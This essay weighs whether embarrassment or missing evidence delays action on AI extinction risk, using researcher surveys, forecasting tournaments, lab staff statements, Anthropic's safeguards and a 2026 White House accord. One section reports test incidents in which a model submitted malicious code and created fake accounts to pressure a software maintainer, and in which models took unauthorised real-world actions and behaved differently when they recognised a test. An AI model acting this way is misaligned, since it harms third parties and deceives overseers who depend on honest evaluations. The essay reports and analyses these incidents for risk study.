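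Neither side has a fair sample. Grace lists dangers that became well known, so concern must have spread somehow in all her cases. Her critics list disasters, where any response must have come too late. Both lists probably leave out disasters that people quietly prevented and mistaken warnings that everybody ignored.

A better sample would start with warnings rather than outcomes. Researchers could take every new hazard described in leading journals during, say, the 1970s, and follow each one for thirty years. They would record when somebody first took a costly precaution, how much it cost, whether a dramatic public event came before it, and whether the danger proved real. They would need to identify the public events without looking at the response, since it is easy to call something an alarm once people have acted on it. If costly action usually came soon after such events and hardly ever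 without them, that would count against Grace, though researchers would still have to work out whether the events had given people permission to act or new evidence of danger.

Such a sample would include some cases where people did act early, with embarrassing results. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It ended the programme that December, after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysing illness. Officials had acted on ambiguous evidence before the danger was obvious, as Yudkowsky asks people to do, and many of them were ridiculed for it. A survey of disasters alone would leave out cases like this and make waiting look like a mistake every time.

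## Private doubt and public response in the case of AI

The AI case is still unresolved, so nobody can have picked it because of its outcome. Researchers were also answering surveys about AI anonymously before Yudkowsky published his essay, so there is a record of what they say about the danger when they aren't named. If embarrassment explains why people hesitate over AI, they should express much more worry in anonymous estimates than in public statements.

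### What researchers say without their names

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, the project Grace leads, surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2022 the typical answer was again 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5 to 10 per cent across four ways of asking the question.

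In 2016 few well-known AI researchers were saying in public that their field might kill everyone, so there was the gap between private doubt and public speech that the permission claim predicts. But a researcher who gives disaster a 5 per cent chance can be optimistic in public without hiding anything. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction.

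Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines about the survey all reported, in some form, that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is a median, which doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

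The wording mattered even more for dates. In 2023 the survey's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Similar groups of researchers with settled private beliefs should not differ by 69 years. Yudkowsky noticed the same kind of gap in the 2016 survey and concluded that respondents had no real estimate to give, so they said what sounded acceptable. If he is right, the surveys do little to support his argument that people conceal private alarm, because respondents had no private estimate to be alarmed by.

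What people know seems to matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. This pattern seems to reflect a difference in information, although people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Opinion about what to do may also have shifted. Respondents in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

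The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security practitioners how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be to outweigh the case for keeping America's lead in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent thought the probability had already reached their own threshold. If they meant what they said, they cannot be waiting for more evidence of danger. Embarrassment may be one reason such views have not slowed the race. Another possible reason is that one official can do little about it, and one respondent expected safety to remain a low priority because of domestic pressure to deregulate.

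### Forecasters who were paid to be right

Forecasting tournaments are a better place to look for sincere doubt, because they reward accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to human survival. Hadshar and the Institute describe how 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

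Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the superforecasters had less incentive to be honest than they would when forecasting an election. But their audience took the subject seriously, and they had four months of other people's arguments to cite if they wanted to sound more worried.

The Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exchange and published the results in 2024. Eleven people who doubted the danger and eleven who feared it spent eight weeks reading and arguing with one another. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for a question whose answer would bring their estimates closer together. The best they found was whether independent testers would report, by 2030, that an AI could copy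 itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even a clear answer to close only a small part of the gap.

The same sceptics gave AI about a 30 per cent chance of bringing extremely bad outcomes for humanity within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40 per cent. People too embarrassed to admit fear of AI would not have given that estimate. The sceptics disagreed with the worried group about timing, as they doubted that the danger would arrive this century.

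The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public more questions in April and May 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

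That question was about when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so respondents had to forecast agreement as well as the arrival of AGI. If Yudkowsky is right that people will go on disputing the signs, agreement could come well after AGI does, and someone who expected AGI in 2040 could reasonably have answered 2050.

Of the experts on the panel, 57.5 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. A person can expect a good outcome and still fear a small chance of a terrible one, but the survey didn't reveal widespread fear that the experts were hiding from colleagues.

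### Sincere and wrong

Sincere doubt can still be badly mistaken. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the errors were enormous, including one that the Forecasting Research Institute reported about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

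| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
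| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median researcher about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd explains his own errors without mentioning embarrassment. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misjudged how test scores rise when progress is steady, and both errors are ordinary mistakes of reasoning. He faced some social pressure, since many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company bosses, but he published anyway and was more bullish than most of the panel.

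The record should make people less willing to defer to superforecasters about how fast AI will improve. It says much less about whether AI will kill anyone. Suppose extinction from AI requires AGI. Then

P(extinction by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2100)

If we combine the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent from the tournament with, for illustration, the later panel's 80 per cent chance of AGI, the last term, the chance of extinction if AGI arrives, is about 0.48 per cent. Even if those forecasters became certain that AGI was coming this century, their estimate of extinction would rise only to that figure. For someone who starts at 20 per cent, the last term is 25 per cent. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives, which a score on a maths test doesn't settle. An early arrival could still raise the last term, because it would leave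 less time for safety research.

### What people inside the laboratories said

The best evidence of a gap between private and public speech comes from people who build AI systems. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

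Several people still working in the industry agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to do what people intend, known as alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, though according to Common Dreams he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

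The order of the replies looks like the chains in Granovetter's model. Hubinger quoted Coxon's post about an hour and twenty minutes after it appeared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI quoted Hubinger a little over three hours later, saying he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. Anna Wang of Anthropic followed that day and said the view was common among her peers. People mainly learned from Coxon's resignation what others believed and what they could now say publicly. It contained no new experiments or facts about the models.

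That supports the permission view, but employees have other reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own. Staff may have been protecting their jobs, their shares or their colleagues. An anonymous survey can show that people hid their views, but not whether they did so out of embarrassment or reluctance to annoy their employer.

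It is also unclear how much anyone had concealed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly signed a warning about extinction three years earlier. Nolan observes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10 per cent that anonymous researchers gave when AI Impacts asked about loss of control in 2022. Some public estimates are far higher than any survey's median. Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The most worried people have the most reason to speak, so comparing those who volunteer an estimate with survey averages can hide a gap between private and public views as easily as reveal one.

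An experiment could better distinguish permission from evidence. Researchers could ask laboratory staff for anonymous estimates and then invite them to publish the same figures under their own names, telling a random half that most of their colleagues had already agreed to do so. If that half published more often, their colleagues' agreement would have given them permission, because they would have recorded their estimates before hearing of it.

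### ChatGPT and a sentence about extinction

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between two of the AI Impacts surveys, offers another way to test the permission claim. Researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median estimates of the risk of extinction stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. What people were willing to say publicly changed much more. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

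The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, explained its purpose in terms Yudkowsky could have used. It wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this and create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The statement gave politicians and other researchers a list of famous names to cite.

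People spoke out more even though the estimated danger hardly changed, as one would expect if they had needed permission. But ChatGPT did add information. A 5 per cent chance of disaster is more pressing if the technology is thirteen years closer. Journalists had also begun asking researchers questions they had rarely asked before.

How much a person learned from ChatGPT also depended on what they already thought. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* describes how its author, on seeing a computer talk, concluded at once that AI beyond human level would arrive in her lifetime. By her account, she had done most of the thinking beforehand, over years of working out what each advance would imply for the next and how long regulation would take. Someone without that preparation could use the same program and learn only that it wrote good limericks.

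In the months after the statement, Britain announced and then held an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. The British government also set up what became the AI Security Institute. Governments had seen ChatGPT spread too, so the timing does not prove that the statement caused any of this. Still, they acted while prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, were publicly dismissing the danger. These steps were easy to take, however. An open letter in March 2023 had asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and none did.

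### Safeguards before the proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards than it had used before, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters to stop people from using it to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models were dangerous enough to need these safeguards. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them.

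No public event prompted this. Anthropic had written a policy in 2023 that tied safeguards to test results for its models, and it applied the policy when the tests became inconclusive. This is close to what Grace recommends, because the information came privately from tests and the company could justify acting by pointing to a rule it had written two years earlier.

The example is limited because Anthropic wrote the rule, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. It also released the model, so the precaution brought some expense and inconvenience but didn't keep a product off the market. A rule that required a company to withhold its best model while a rival sold one would be a harder test.

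### An incident with two readings

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, could carry out cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

In October the institute published an analysis in which it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent. When the institute asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic published its own analysis and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

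People can read the incident in at least two ways. A worried reader learns that a model may do to a stranger what it describes as harmful, and that the improvement in newer models could come partly from recognising a test. A relaxed reader points out that the institute had switched off the safeguards and left the internet connected, that nothing bad happened, and that later versions behaved better. In a 2023 comment about a misbehaving Microsoft chatbot, the writer Gwern Branwen said that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible happened that time. Readers of *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* later quoted his comment.

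The incident was one of several that summer. Nolan reports that models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. In late July, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated.

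People acted well before anyone agreed on what the incidents meant, and before the October analyses existed. The incidents gave staff who were already worried something concrete to cite, but they also gave everybody new evidence, so this case can't show whether people acted because they had cover or because they had learned something new. The pauses were also narrow. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

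### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

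The accord provided no evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it could still change what a company thinks is wise to do. An executive who pays for an audit can now tell investors that the White House asked for it and that five rivals are paying too. This gives the executive social cover. It also eases a competitive problem, since a firm may fall behind if it spends on safety and its rivals don't. The accord is more like the loudspeaker in the butchers and bakers experiment than a fire alarm.

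Coxon's posts, the July letter, the summer's incidents and several years of lobbying all preceded the accord, so their order doesn't show which of them mattered. The accord was also reached without general agreement. Only a few months earlier, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected AI to benefit the country. But auditors and safety teams are modest measures if the danger is what Hubinger thinks it is, and the first deadline has not yet passed.

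### The 2017 predictions

Yudkowsky's central forecast in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that the signs of AGI would remain arguable, has held up well. He imagined sceptics, late in the process, pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, yet in the year it solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the median expert on the panel still did not expect agreement on AGI until 2050.

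Some of his other expectations were less accurate. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* he wrote that prestigious heads of research groups would keep publishing articles about the folly of worrying. Some have, but the heads of three of the most advanced laboratories signed the 2023 statement. He also expected any general panic to be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film and focused on trivial dangers. Public concern in 2023 and 2026 instead followed real advances and incidents, and much of it was about the danger he cares about most.

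He thought people's knowledge would probably stay roughly the same until very near the end. Grace found this confusing, and predicted that the evidence and discussion would keep changing. So far her prediction has held up better. Researchers' forecast dates moved by thirteen years between two surveys. On the panel's ten-point scale of how important a technology is, superforecasters who answered twice in nine months raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts moved less, from 7.86 to 8.06. People revised their views gradually as evidence came in, without a single event that prompted everybody to do so.

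Saying that AGI may be close has also become fairly respectable. Yudkowsky allowed for this, but only very shortly before AGI arrived, when the signs had become blatant. Nobody can yet tell whether he was right about the timing. If AGI arrives in 2028, the change came late, as he expected. If it arrives in 2050, people will have discussed the danger openly for decades beforehand, and he will have been wrong about how long embarrassment would last.

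Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that agreement can be slow because science, like a court, excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting beliefs can accept the verdict. This explanation doesn't depend on embarrassment or private doubt. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and something like a consensus took about eighty years to form. If institutions apply the same standard to AI, officials could believe in the danger, feel free to say so, and still consider it too speculative to act on.

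### Whether a warning shot would be enough

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes what he calls the law of continued failure, which is in tension with the permission claim. He writes that a country foolish enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of the numbers. A country able to respond well to that shock would have chosen better passwords in the first place. On this view, an alarm might remove everyone's embarrassment and still leave institutions making the same mistakes.

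His colleague Nate Soares applied the idea to governments. In early 2021 he had advised people to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. He thought that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, after Covid-19 had killed millions and cost trillions, no similar event would get them to cooperate on AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that the effort had achieved approximately nothing. He thought the biological problem was far easier, because only a handful of researchers wanted the work to continue, while enormous commercial interests want to build AI.

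Permission to worry may not be enough to produce a response. By 2021 the danger of pandemics was common knowledge and nobody looked foolish for worrying about it, yet the US Congress dropped $30 billion of proposed spending on preparing for the next one. Commenters blamed competing priorities and a lack of grassroots support, which have little to do with embarrassment.

Covid-19 was a poor alarm for gain-of-function research, though, because scientists disagreed, and still do, about whether the virus came from a laboratory. It showed that pandemics are terrible, which few people had doubted, but not whether such research had caused one. An AI incident with a clear cause might give governments a better reason to act.

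Soares considered two replies. One was that governments might only need to do something small and imprecise about AI. He found this reply hard to understand. The other was that the people giving sensible advice in 2021 were young and little known, and would have more influence by the next crisis. He had some sympathy with that, but thought that anyone who relied on it had to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041.

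Soares's readers offered counterexamples. Governments reacted forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, repaired their computers before the year 2000 without waiting for a disaster, and helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and they track asteroids. One commenter suggested that the response depends on whether a danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether it strikes suddenly, and whether a remedy is ready. Another, who had worked on British policy during the pandemic, had found that policy surprisingly easy to influence. A third defended Soares, replying that AGI is a harder problem than any of the counterexamples, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

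Later events weaken his argument a little. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a stricter policy, though the order came five years after the pandemic began and fell far short of a global ban. Another commenter in 2022 mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance that, by 2028, some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously. After ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the letter from 1,300 laboratory employees, that figure looks much too low, even if people could disagree about which event was responsible.

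Soares is still working on the social side of the problem. In 2025 he urged people who fear AI to say so plainly and without apology, because in his experience listeners, including officials, take the subject more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of it. That year he and Yudkowsky also published a book calling for an international halt to the race to build machines smarter than people. Their position is consistent if embarrassment is one of several obstacles, so that removing it helps but is not enough.

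How much a warning achieves may depend on preparation. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety expected things to go straight from apparently fine to lost, and that this now looks less likely, yet hardly anybody is planning what to do after an ambiguous incident. A plan would have to address commercial and competitive pressure as well as embarrassment. When Marks explained why companies keep building something they fear, he named commercial pressure and the worry that a less responsible competitor would get there first. Employees who can say this in public, under their own names, already have permission to speak, but they still have a reason to carry on unless their rivals stop too.
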